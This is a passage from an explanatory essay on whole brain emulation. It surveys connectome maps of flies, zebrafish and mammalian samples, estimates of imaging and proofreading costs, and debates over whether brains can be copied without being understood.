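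Both maps came from female flies, so researchers could compare two individuals, and some differences were large. The FlyWire fly had almost twice as many neurons in its mushroom body, a structure involved in smell, as the hemibrain fly. Davi Bock, a neurobiologist who worked on the comparison, told Scientific American that the hemibrain fly might have starved while it was growing. One animal's connectome therefore does not reliably show how another's brain is wired, even in a species whose brains are fairly uniform.

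#### The male fly

The largest finished map covers the brain and nerve cord (the equivalent of a spinal cord) of one male fruit fly. The Janelia Research Campus in Virginia led the work with Google Research and two groups in Cambridge, England. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Seven ion-beam microscopes ran for 13 months and recorded 160 trillion voxels, each 8 nanometres across, from 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue. Google segmented the images with flood-filling networks, and teams at Janelia and Cambridge proofread the results. The group released the map in October 2025 and published it in *Cell* in September 2026.

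The map is "complete" in the sense that it includes nearly every neuron. Berg and colleagues proofread every fragment with more than 100 synaptic connections, and 98.9 per cent of the cell nuclei they detected in neurons belong to a proofread neuron. The synapses are less certain. Software found them automatically, and in tests 82 per cent of its detections were real and it missed 19 per cent of the real synapses. Many of the detected synapses also sit on tiny twigs that nobody has attached to a neuron, and only 40.1 per cent of the 312 million connections, or about 125 million, have a proofread neuron at both ends. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* gives this lower figure for the whole map.

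The effect of this loss is limited because many neurons are linked by more than one synapse. The 125 million usable synapses link about 25.6 million pairs of neurons, an average of nearly five per pair. If the missing twigs are spread fairly evenly, most strong links will still appear in the map, but weaker than they really are. Links of only one or two synapses could be missing entirely, and an emulation that depended on them would need a better map than any that exists for an adult fly.

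The male map also gives the best evidence so far on how much of a brain's wiring plan is shared across a species. Berg and colleagues sorted the neurons into 11,691 types by their shape and connections, and matched 97.5 per cent of the neurons to a type in an earlier fly map. Of the types in the brain, 7,205 look the same in both sexes, 114 differ in shape, 262 exist only in males and 69 only in females. The classification seems to be becoming more stable, as an earlier comparison had to revise more than 44 per cent of the hemibrain's types, whereas this one revised about 4 per cent of FlyWire's neurons. This consistency across animals is encouraging for a generic emulation, whose builders could combine data from several animals type by type, but it does not help much with the details that make one fly different from the next.

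Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) reports that the same team had also imaged a female's brain and nerve cord and was in the early stages of reconstructing them, and that another group had released a first version of its own female connectome.

#### The zebrafish larva

A larval zebrafish is transparent and has a brain small enough to image whole, so researchers can watch its neurons fire and then map the same animal's brain. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva while it performed behavioural tasks and then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. The project succeeded only after hundreds of attempts and has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

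Schons expected the full connectome of the larval zebrafish in 2026. The segmentation was complete by 2025, but proofreading was still under way. In September 2026, Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* still listed the larval zebrafish as a near-term aim, along with adult *Danionella*, a tiny relative of the zebrafish. The finished zebrafish map will be more useful for emulation than its size suggests, because it will be paired with recordings of activity from the same animal, which the fly maps lack.

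#### Mouse and human samples

Researchers have mapped only samples of mammalian brains. The largest from a mouse comes from MICrONS, a consortium that a US intelligence research agency set up in 2016. It began with a block of cortex 250 × 140 × 90 micrometres, then mapped a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. Before cutting the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of its neurons in the living mouse. The images take up more than a petabyte (10<sup>15</sup> bytes). By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected the axons of only about 1,700 neurons, less than 2 per cent of the total.

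The human sample is a slab of temporal cortex 170 micrometres thick, removed from a woman during epilepsy surgery. Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a map of it in 2024. The slab is about 1.05 cubic millimetres, less than a millionth of a human brain, and imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Experts took more than 3.5 hours per neuron to correct the remaining errors. That is far less than the 40 hours for a mouse neuron, perhaps because axons soon leave such a thin slab, so there is less to trace.

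### Progress towards a whole mouse brain

Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain at the resolution of single synapses. In September 2026 Google Research still described the male fly's connectome as the largest brain map to date. Zanichelli and colleagues' figure of twenty microscopes working for four years is a projection, though it is sometimes cited as if it described a finished scan.

The main public programme to map the mouse brain is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2023 with $150 million for 11 projects over five years. According to Schons, it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

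Two of the projects each aim to map up to 10 cubic millimetres. One, led by Harvard with $33 million, is mapping part of the hippocampus, and its images should take up about 25 petabytes. Changes in the NIH's priorities seem to have disrupted its funding in early 2025, though the technical work appeared to be continuing without NIH money. The other, led by the Allen Institute in Seattle, received about $6.1 million in its first year to image a loop of connections between the cortex and deeper parts of the brain. It plans to use two 91-beam microscopes for five years. At the same pace, imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take a hundred such microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest 40 to 50, which would require each one to work about twice as fast as in the Allen project.

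Other money is going into wider use of the existing tools. Bock, whose laboratory took the images for the female fly map, wants to apply the technology across biology, in what The Transmitter describes as a $19 million effort.

### How much data, and how many microscopes?

A row of 100,000 voxels, each 10 nanometres wide, is a millimetre long, so a cubic millimetre contains 100,000<sup>3</sup> = 10<sup>15</sup> voxels. At one byte per voxel, that is a petabyte of data, close to what the mouse and human samples produced.

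- A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres has 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> voxels, or 500 petabytes.
- A human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres has 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> voxels, or 1.2 zettabytes.

Zanichelli and colleagues allow two bytes per voxel, which doubles both figures. The world had an estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage in 2025, so one uncompressed human scan could fill more than a tenth of it. Using 25-nanometre voxels instead of 10-nanometre ones would shrink the data by a factor of 2.5<sup>3</sup>, or about 16, but would make the thinnest axons harder to follow.

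Compression may help even more. One AI-based method has shrunk electron-microscope images by a factor of up to 128 without making the neurons harder to reconstruct. With that much compression, a human brain scanned at two bytes per voxel would take up about 19 exabytes (an exabyte is a thousand petabytes), which is within the range of the largest data centres. Moving the data also looks manageable. A one-year scan would produce about 600 terabits a second, or about 5 after compression, and the particle detectors at CERN already deliver about 400 terabits a second after filtering.

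Imaging time is a bigger obstacle. The number of years that one microscope would need is

microscope-years = (volume in mm³ × 10<sup>15</sup>) / (voxels per second × 3.16 × 10<sup>7</sup>)

where 3.16 × 10<sup>7</sup> is the number of seconds in a year. A multi-beam electron microscope that averages 200 million voxels a second images about 6.3 cubic millimetres a year. The table compares it with three other methods. The first two rows use the volumes that real projects imaged, with slightly different voxel sizes, and the last uses the intended speed of a design.

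| Method | mm³ per microscope per year | Microscope-years, mouse | Microscope-years, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ion-beam milling, as for the male fly | 0.011 | 46,000 | 110 million |
| Sixteenfold expansion and a confocal microscope (LICONN) | 1.35 | 370 | 890,000 |
| Multi-beam electron microscope | 6.3 | 79 | 190,000 |
| Photoemission electron microscope (planned speed) | 32 | 16 | 38,000 |

The method used for the best fly map is therefore far too slow for a mammal's brain. With multi-beam microscopes, a single large facility could scan a mouse brain, but scanning a human brain in ten years would take 19,000 of these microscopes. Only a handful of laboratories worldwide own several fast electron microscopes.

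### A mouse for $20 billion or for $100 million?

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published an estimate for a complete mouse connectome. According to Schons, the imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. Three years later, Schons puts a full mouse map at about $100 million and five years. Zanichelli and colleagues also say a first mouse connectome would cost upwards of $100 million.

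Proofreading accounts for nearly all of the difference and at least 95 per cent of the Wellcome total. By PATHFINDER's figures, proofreading could speed up from 800 to 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At the old speed, a mouse brain would need 625 million hours of proofreading, which at $10 an hour would cost about $6.3 billion, close to the lower end of Wellcome's range. At the new speed, it would need 7.4 million hours and cost about $74 million.

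Adding Wellcome's imaging budget gives roughly $270 million to $370 million. In the same essay, Schons puts the cost of a first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions", assuming software does nearly all the proofreading. Later ones would cost tens of millions, because the microscopes would already be paid for.

Getting down to $100 million would also require cheaper imaging, and the argument that this is possible relies on expansion microscopy. An advanced electron microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and about as much again to maintain over three to five years. The ExA-SPIM light-sheet microscope costs $175,000 to $250,000 and records 946 million voxels a second, several times as many as a multi-beam electron microscope. It has imaged whole mouse brains, expanded threefold, in 24 hours per colour. But even after fourfold expansion, it resolves only about 250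 nanometres sideways and 750 in depth, much too coarse to trace every neuron. Its developers are working on a lens that should reach 50 to 150 nanometres with more expansion, which is still coarser than the 20 that LICONN achieves.

The lower estimate therefore assumes the speed of one light microscope, the resolution of another, and automatic proofreading that works as well on expanded tissue as PATHFINDER does on electron-microscope images. Nobody has yet demonstrated this combination. Schons also counts protein barcodes among the advances that make $100 million possible, but no virus yet delivers them to nearly all of a mouse's neurons. An estimate of a few hundred million dollars is better supported, but it also depends on PATHFINDER achieving the same gain across an entire brain.

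### A human brain

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and about 2,400 times the volume. Imaging costs grow with volume, so scaling up Wellcome's imaging budget puts a human scan with electron microscopes at $480 billion to $720 billion. Proofreading at PATHFINDER's speed would take about nine million working years and cost about $180 billion at $10 an hour, compared with $15 trillion at the speed before PATHFINDER.

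Schons's own extrapolation is lower. He multiplies the mouse figures by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after that, at current prices for microscopes and storage. Scaling by brain volume instead would more than double both figures. The estimate still assumes that people will have almost no proofreading to do. Even if software needed human help with only one neuron in a thousand, people would have to correct 86 million neurons.

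Researchers often track progress by the cost per neuron, which has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on flies and zebrafish. Mapping a mouse brain for $1 billion would require a cost of about $10 per neuron. Mapping a human brain would require about one cent per neuron on the same budget, or a little over a dollar on a budget of $100 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues extrapolate the trend towards $1 per neuron by 2030.

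That trend is a poor guide to mammals because each of their neurons comes with more tissue to image and trace. A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's but 10,000 times the volume, or about 20 times as much tissue per neuron. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. Cutting that to $1 by 2030 would take a thousandfold improvement in about four years, and PATHFINDER offers at most an 84-fold improvement.

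Cheap light microscopes could lower the cost of imaging a human brain much more than better software could. LICONN's voxels are deeper than they are wide, so a human brain would need about 4.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> of them. If a microscope could record them at ExA-SPIM's speed, the scan would take about 16,500 microscope-years. Buying 16,500 such microscopes and running them for a year would cost $3 billion to $4 billion at today's price for ExA-SPIM, less than a hundredth of the cost with electron microscopes.

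This leaves out the labour of preparing the tissue, which would be enormous. A 50-micrometre-thick slice across a whole human brain would swell into a sheet of gel more than two metres wide, and there would be nearly two thousand slices. The expanded brain would fill about five cubic metres. Technicians would have to cut it into pieces that fit under a microscope, keep track of every piece, and repeat the staining and imaging for each additional set of proteins needed for the model.

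Emulating a particular person requires scanning that person's brain, so the relevant figure is the cost of each later scan, not the cost of the first human connectome. Schons's extrapolation still puts each later scan in the tens of billions of dollars.

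## Can a brain be copied without being understood?

A finished human connectome would be a static wiring diagram. To turn it into an emulation, someone would have to write a rule for how each neuron and synapse responds to its inputs, and fill in many values that the images do not show. The deepest disagreement about feasibility is probably over whether they would also have to understand how the brain thinks. If that understanding is unnecessary, emulation mostly needs better microscopes, more measurements of cells and a lot of money. If it is necessary, emulation has to wait for neuroscience, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect money to speed up understanding much less readily than it adds microscopes.

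### The argument for copying

The economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy run by emulated workers, agrees with Sandberg and Bostrom that the builders could manage with very little understanding of the whole. Their shared argument has four premises:

1. Some level of detail, well above single atoms, is enough. A model that gets everything right at that level will behave as the brain does, whatever finer detail it leaves out.
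2. At that level, the brain consists of a manageable number of kinds of part.
3. Experimenters can measure how each kind of part responds to its inputs, and write a rule that reproduces the response.
4. A scan can show which parts a particular brain contains, what condition they are in and how they connect.

If all four are true, a computer that applies the rules to the scanned parts will behave like the original brain, even if nobody knows what any of its circuits are for.

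Sandberg and Bostrom say that an emulation requires knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and how it responds to signals, but very little about why it is organised that way or what it contributes to thought. They call this assumption "non-organicism". Suppose the brain combines the colour, shape and movement of an object into one perception by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm. A correct model of the neurons would produce the rhythm even if the modellers had never heard of the theory.

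In Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compares copying a brain to keeping old software in use after replacing the machine it ran on. A programmer could study what the software does, infer its logic and rewrite it from scratch. Alternatively, the programmer could write an emulator, which makes the replacement machine behave like the original, so nobody has to read the software's code. Hanson thinks emulated people would inherit human desires in the same way, as unread "spaghetti code" left by evolution.

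Comparing brain emulation to computer emulation makes the conclusion easy to grasp but does not support the premises. Someone who writes an emulator for an old computer can usually consult its manual. The emulator can ignore the exact voltages inside the chips because engineers designed the machine so that programs depend only on a fixed list of instructions. Nobody designed the brain so that its physical details could be ignored in this way. A program also sits in memory, where anyone can copy it exactly without knowing how the processor works, whereas the brain stores what it has learned in the same cells that do the processing.

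### Does any level of detail suffice?

Physics has examples of both possibilities. A laser contains an enormous number of atoms interacting with light, but a much simpler description of how each pattern of light grows and fades predicts the beam accurately. There is no such shortcut for a turbulent fluid, because small eddies keep altering large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that the brain might resemble the turbulent fluid, since stimulating a single neuron can sometimes change an animal's decision. They suggest several levels of detail below which a model might not need to go. It might replace a synapse's detailed chemistry with a simple rule for how the synapse affects its target, or track concentrations instead of individual molecules. They think it less likely that modellers could ignore individual neurons and treat small columns of cortex as the units. If no such level existed,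 they say, whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

Almost any physicalist would agree that a perfect model of every atom would behave like a brain. But the argument for copying a brain without understanding it also requires a level of detail coarse enough to scan and compute. A more detailed model is less likely to leave out something important, but more likely to be impossible to compute. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who tries to work out the brain's algorithms, illustrates the problem in a discussion of the essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026). He says that the fastest computer available could not run *Pong*, an arcade game from 1972, in real time if it had to simulate every transistor. An ordinary laptop runs *Pong* easily because the game's programmer knows its logic and can ignore the transistors.

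Hanson expects a usable level because of how brains evolved. Brains exist to process signals, so natural selection should have made that processing robust. The variables that carry signals should therefore be fairly well isolated from everything else in a cell. He adds that most brain signals seem to be spikes, which are easy to tell apart from other activity. He also points to artificial ears and eyes, which restore some hearing or sight by replacing only the signals.

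Artificial ears are weaker evidence than they look. A cochlear implant sends the auditory nerve a crude version of what a healthy ear would send, and the patient's brain spends months learning to use it. This shows that a living brain can adapt to a poor substitute for one of its inputs. In an emulation, every part would be a substitute, and the builders would also have to reproduce the brain's ability to adapt. Hanson's argument is also more relevant to whether emulation is possible than to when it will arrive. In *The Age of Em* he allows up to a thousand years for scientists to understand in detail how single brain cells handle signals, although he told Horgan that the necessary technologies would probably arrive within about a century.

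A more cautious view is that a sufficient level may exist, but nobody can yet say where it is. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter* (2019), De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, says he thinks science cannot yet put any limit on how much biological detail matters. In his view, many of the field's usual simplifications have no solid basis and persist out of habit. He thinks researchers should find out what the brain's mechanisms do before deciding which of them a model can leave out. On this view, premise 1 may still be true, but it is much less useful to someone who hoped to avoid that research.

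### Byrnes's case against copying

*8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (Byrnes, 2023) makes the fullest case against copying a brain without understanding it. Byrnes wants a human connectome as much as Hanson's side does, and expects it to be the slow and expensive part of the work, but the two sides disagree about what to do next. Under the copying plan, researchers would measure how neurons respond until they could write a rule for each kind. The resulting program would list billions of neurons, with each one's number, properties and connections. Byrnes would have researchers use the connectome to reverse-engineer the brain instead. Their program would be readable, with learning algorithms and sensibly named variables, plus huge tables of numbers from one person's scan.

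Byrnes would prefer the copying plan to work, because an unreadable copy of a kind and clever person would be useful and hard to misuse. Other people could learn from a readable copy how to build new and more dangerous minds with the same algorithms. But he doesn't think the copying plan is viable, and three of his examples show why.

When young animals suckle, neurons in the mother's hypothalamus that make the hormone oxytocin fire together in a burst every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of oxytocin into the blood, which makes the milk flow. The neuroscientist Gareth Leng, whose group worked on the problem, says the timing was hard to explain. No synapses or electrical junctions linked the cells, and they released oxytocin inside the brain from sites other than synapses, without spikes controlling the release. An explanation took another twenty years. In a computer model published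 in 2008, the neurons release oxytocin and a second kind of chemical from their dendrites, which normally receive signals, and both spread through the surrounding fluid to other cells.

What these cells do can be described in one sentence, but researchers took decades to reproduce it from the properties of single neurons, even though they knew what they were trying to reproduce and the cells are unusually easy to reach. The example counts against premise 4, because a map of synapses would show no connection between cells that act together. It also counts against premise 3, since an experimenter who measured only responses to synaptic input would have missed the mechanism. But the researchers did eventually succeed, and future modellers can include release from dendrites from the start. How serious a problem this is for copying depends on how many undiscovered mechanisms like this one remain,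 which is unknown.

The second example is a process that takes hours. An animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food in future. According to Byrnes, the aversion does not form if the sickness comes within minutes or only after several days. In 2015, Adaikkan and Rosenblum offered an explanation. A new taste sets off two molecular changes in neurons of the insular cortex. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes later, and one wears off after about three hours, the other after about eight. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the last few seconds would struggle to explain how these cells behave. An emulation could do without food aversions, but Byrnes suspects that similar slow processes matter for ordinary thinking. People seem to find it easier to use an idea they had three hours ago than one they last thought about yesterday. This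 again counts against premise 3. Such responses may be measurable, but each measurement would take hours, and the experimenter would first have to suspect that the responses existed.

The third example is the "synaptic triad" in the thalamus, a region deep in the brain that passes signals to the cortex. Most synapses join two neurons, but a triad joins three, and one of them works backwards, sending its output from a dendrite. Byrnes expects the brain to contain many more parts as strange as this one. He also mentions metabotropic receptors. When a chemical binds to one, it starts a chain of reactions inside the cell instead of just opening a channel in the membrane. These reactions can change almost anything about the cell, including which genes are active, over almost any length of time.

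#### As many kinds of part as functions?

Byrnes draws a general argument against premise 2 from the third example. The copying plan has to measure *N* different parts, such as each type of neuron, and the reverse-engineering plan has to understand *M* different functional components. Copying looks attractive if *N* is much smaller than *M*, as it would be if evolution had built a huge variety of machines from a few standard parts. Byrnes suspects that the two numbers are about equal. He puts *M* at no more than hundreds or low thousands, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which also have to build the rest of the body.

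Nobody has counted either number for a human. The male fly's neurons fall into 11,691 types, which suggests that *N* can be large even in a small brain. But researchers defined those types by shape and connections, and many may respond to signals in the same way. Genes should also limit *N* to some extent, as they do *M*, since the same genes specify the cells.

Even if *N* and *M* were equal, copying could be easier than understanding. Working out what a circuit is for takes insight, while laboratories could automate measuring how a type of cell responds to a thousand inputs. That advantage shrinks if the important responses are as slow and unexpected as the ones in Byrnes's examples.

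#### Debugging a copy

Byrnes's other general point applies even if all four premises are true. The first model built from the parts will certainly contain mistakes. The oxytocin researchers could tell their early models were wrong because they knew the cells should pulse every few minutes. Someone who copies a brain without knowing what its circuits do cannot check most of them this way. They can see that the emulated person fails to speak, but they cannot tell which of thousands of circuits is at fault, or whether the scan left out something essential.

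Byrnes gives the example of gene activity in the cell nucleus. He believes that learning happens mainly at synapses, but does not think modellers can safely ignore the nucleus. If they knew what a particular gene's activity was for, they could judge what a model would lose without it, and perhaps find a simpler substitute. Without that knowledge, they would only have a simulation that failed to match the data.

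Reverse engineers have a further advantage, because once they understand a mechanism they can go back and measure what the first scan missed. If that scan was destructive, they can still improve a generic emulation by scanning another brain, but the first scan may have destroyed any missing information that was specific to one person.

### The crustacean stomach circuit

Crabs and lobsters have a cluster of about thirty neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, that drives the rhythmic movements of the stomach. Neuroscientists have known its wiring for decades and have studied it with electrodes, cell biology and computer models. Eve Marder's group still cannot fully explain how even small parts of the circuit work, according to a passage from *The Idea of the Brain* that Byrnes quotes but says he has not checked. In 1980 the neuroscientist Allen Selverston published a much-discussed article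 asking whether such circuits could be understood at all, and according to the book, the picture has only become more complicated since.

The passage is mainly about how hard it is to explain a circuit of thirty neurons. According to the copying argument, copying does not require an explanation, so this difficulty does not make copying 86 billion neurons hopeless. Sandberg and Bostrom mention the same ganglion for the opposite reason, as one of the few networks whose computer models are not far simpler than the real thing. They expect an emulation to be a detailed model that nobody can explain.

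According to the book, the same identified neuron can behave very differently in two individuals, and it can change its composition over time. This finding is more troubling for copying because cells of one kind would not share one rule, so measuring a few examples of each kind would not be enough. Each neuron would need its own settings, and the scan would have to reveal them. This moves the difficulty from premise 3 to premise 4, and electron microscopes do not directly show the ion channels and receptors that would matter most.

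### Mandelbaum on what the wiring leaves out

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that a connectome alone probably could not reproduce someone's personality, intelligence and experience. A connectome is a wiring diagram, and it leaves out the many chemicals, such as serotonin, dopamine and histamine, that change how neurons behave. These chemicals, called neuromodulators, can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, they can affect every neuron and synapse. Hormones such as testosterone also affect behaviour, and drugs can quickly make a person sleepy, calm or excited, probably without altering any connections.

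Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports similar warnings from researchers. Barry Bentley reported that a synapse joins only about 1 per cent of the pairs of neurons in *C. elegans* that show correlated activity, which he took as a sign that many signals travel by other routes. Some of these correlations must have a simpler cause, since a third neuron can drive both members of a pair. Renaud Jolivet pointed out that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, make up about 80 per cent of the cells in the cortex, and that researchers lack good computational models of what glia do.

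Sandberg and Bostrom do not think that wiring is enough, so all this is a strong objection only to people who do. The finest level that most of their workshop favoured includes neurotransmitter concentrations. A scan would not have to capture every chemical in the blood at the moment of death, because a model with accurate receptors could receive its hormones from a simulated body and would respond to a simulated sedative. Mandelbaum's examples do show that premise 4 has to cover every neuron's receptors as well as its connections.

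Mandelbaum offers two interpretations of the evidence and thinks both are bad for emulation. On the first, the mind depends on what chemicals do inside and around neurons. Another material could still reproduce it in principle, but the builders would have to know and record far more, perhaps down to single molecules. He concludes that this undermines the promise of copying without understanding. But he treats the need for more detail and the need for more understanding as one problem. A finer level always requires more data and computing, but on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale it tends to require less understanding. Needing molecular detail could make emulation impractical without making it depend on a theory of thought.

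The second interpretation is the "biological theory" of consciousness, which the philosopher Ned Block has defended. It holds that experience depends on the brain's particular biology, so a computer model would not feel anything. Mandelbaum considers the theory a serious option but does not claim that it is true. He argues that it would matter even to someone who only wanted emulations to work. Desire and motivation seem to involve feelings, so an emulation without feelings might have no desires, and an agent without desires might not have beliefs either. Such an emulation would only perform calculations, and nobody would know how to control it.

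This step is less convincing. When a person gets up to make coffee, neurons in the motor cortex fire and muscles contract. A model that reproduced the firing of every neuron would send the same commands to its simulated muscles, whether or not it felt any wish for coffee. Mandelbaum's conclusion would follow only if the feeling changed the firing in a way the model failed to capture. In that case the model would predict the firing wrongly, so premise 1 would fail, and experiments could detect the error. The biological theory gives much more reason to doubt that an emulation would be conscious than to doubt that it would act.

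### Koene's change of emphasis

The neuroscientist Randal Koene founded Carboncopies, a non-profit foundation devoted to brain emulation, according to MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014). In a podcast interview he said that he used to emphasise that knowing the underlying mechanisms was enough to copy a brain, and that he now considers this "a bit naïve". That view assumes that researchers have collected the right data, chosen the right model and converted the data correctly into the model's settings. Each assumption needs testing, which requires knowing what a correct result looks like.

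Koene's example is the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Before researchers can ask whether a model is Steve's hippocampus, they have to check that it works like a human hippocampus, which requires knowing quite a lot about how one works but not understanding Steve. General knowledge of human brains would let them build a model they could test, and data from Steve's scan would then make it his. Foresight Institute reports that at the 2023 workshop, Koene added that as a model gets larger, small errors accumulate and the number of possible combinations of settings explodes.

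This is close to Byrnes's point about debugging, and Sandberg and Bostrom conceded part of it in 2008. They wrote that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", because researchers need theories to decide which data are relevant and some knowledge of higher-level phenomena to test their simulations. None of these people believes that a team could succeed while knowing nothing about what the brain does, but they disagree about how much it would need to know. Koene wants the team to know enough to recognise a working hippocampus. Byrnes thinks that by the time a model works, its builders will understand the algorithms well enough to write them down.

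### Testing on animals and fitting to recordings

The usual reply to the debugging problem is to start with small animals. Researchers can leave one kind of detail out of the model at a time and see whether it still behaves like the animal. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* (2025) recommends animals with fewer than a million neurons, because researchers can already record activity across the whole brain in some of them and collect wiring and molecular data from many individuals. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that because brains share an evolutionary history, work on flies and mice would show whether a detail such as the state of protein complexes matters, and would do so long before anyone tried to emulate a person.

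Sandberg and Bostrom propose a sequence of tests that starts with an animal that has a fixed set of neurons, such as the roundworm, and moves through an insect or snail that can learn to mice, larger mammals and finally humans. They also suggest training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation can still do what the animal learned. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* adds that a simulated worm should react as the real one would when poked or exposed to light, and should keep acting like a real worm over time without building up errors.

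Recordings of neurons address Byrnes's debugging objection more directly than behaviour does. If researchers know how each neuron in an animal fired during an experiment, they can adjust the model's unknown settings until its neurons fire in the same way. Comparing the model with the recording shows which neurons are wrong, even if nobody knows what those neurons are for. This weakens the objection considerably for animals in which such recordings are possible, but does not remove it, because many different settings can fit the same recording and then give different results in a new situation. Models of worms and flies are the main evidence on how serious this problem is.

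It also does not carry over directly to people, since nobody expects to record every neuron in a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure relates to function in small animals, then using that to predict the settings of neurons in larger brains from images alone. Their best example is a 2021 study by Holler and colleagues that combined electrical recordings with electron microscopy in slices of mouse cortex and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objects that this recovers only one of many settings, and that changes in gene activity or cell shape over minutes, hours and days will be much harder to infer. Both points seem right. Synaptic strength is probably the most valuable single quantity to read from an image, and the slow processes in Byrnes's examples are among the least likely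 to be visible.

Experiments on human tissue could fill some of the gap. Foresight Institute describes a plan by the researcher David Dalrymple to experiment on living slices of human brain and on organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from human cells, and to have AI use the results to estimate the settings that a scan cannot show. Another group at the workshop proposed a cheaper test that needs no tissue. They would delete some of the information about an artificial neural network, to mimic an imperfect scan, and see whether software could restore the network's function. Because the original network is fully known, they could measure exactly how much each kind of missing information matters. But artificial networks have no metabotropic receptors, so success would not show that the method works on a brain.

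The abstract of *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* describes the choice of how much detail to include as a trade-off between a model's performance and the resources needed to collect its data and run it. Functional tests can guide that choice, but only for the abilities they cover. For example, even if a mouse model could solve every maze, that would tell us little about how much detail is needed to emulate language.

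### Training a network on a brain's behaviour

A third plan, known as distillation, is to train an artificial neural network on a brain's inputs and outputs, without measuring every part or explaining the whole. Jacob Cannell, who worked on the plan with several others at the 2023 workshop, describes it in a comment on Byrnes's essay. He agrees with Byrnes that building a brain from its low-level details would be far too complex and expensive. But a system's inputs and outputs contain indirect information about the structure that produced them, and a network trained on enough of this data can recover some of that structure. Cannell argues that networks trained on pictures with human-written captions have already absorbed part of the human visual system in this way.

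Foresight Institute lists the project as "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads", with an estimated cost of about $10 million. The team would film and record a mouse throughout its life in a laboratory full of sensors. They would build a virtual copy of the mouse's body and surroundings, and train a network to control the virtual body as the real mouse controls its own. After two years, they would give the mouse and the model new tasks and compare their reactions. Cannell's comment adds a second stage, in which another network learns to predict the first network's settings from a scan of the mouse's brain. If that worked, a scan might be enough to model an animal that nobody had filmed.

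Gwern, a writer who took part in the same group, has proposed a version that relies more on brain data. Each network would learn to reproduce the data from one brain region, and together the networks would learn to match signals from the whole brain, such as EEG (electrical activity measured at the scalp). Researchers could later replace individual networks with more realistic simulations. They might also be able to upload a particular person by scanning only the regions that distinguish that person from others.

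A network trained only on behaviour is a simulation, not an emulation, because nothing forces its internal workings to match the brain's. Cannell claims only functional equivalence, which would be enough for some purposes. Someone who wants a virtual mouse for testing drugs might not care how it works inside if it reacts correctly to drugs that were not in its training data. The internal workings matter much more when the goal is to preserve a person's memories, because a memory that never affected the recorded behaviour would leave no trace in the network, as with the language model trained on a diary.

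The boundary between imitation and emulation becomes less clear as the training data include more measurements from inside the brain. A network that had to match the activity of every neuron, and whose connections had to follow a connectome, would share much of the brain's internal structure. If it also responded correctly when experimenters silenced or stimulated particular neurons, there would be good reason to call it an emulation, however its builders had found the settings. Cannell's second stage falls between imitation and emulation because it would use a real scan but predict the settings of a network that had learned only to imitate behaviour.

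Most practical plans for copying a brain already include some training of this kind, to fill in what the scan does not show. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes how this could go wrong. Software would find learning rules that make the model perform well, but not necessarily the rules that human neurons follow. The result could act just like a particular person for thirty seconds and then slowly turn into something else as it learned, so a short conversation would not reveal the difference.

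## Do models built from a worm's or a fly's wiring behave like the animal?

The roundworm *C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to emulate. It has 302 neurons and, by the count in *Innate Orientating Behavior of a Multi-Legged Robot*, a little over 5,000 synapses, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Forty years later, nobody has built a faithful emulation. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student working towards one, concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. The failure alone is weak evidence for his conclusion, because Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Experiments that compare the worm's wiring with the signals that travel through it are more informative.

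### The roundworm

A map of synapses doesn't show properties such as whether one neuron excites or inhibits another, and how strongly. Experimenters can measure these by switching on one neuron and watching the others. They can do this with light in the worm, because its body is transparent and its neurons can be engineered to respond to light and to glow when active.

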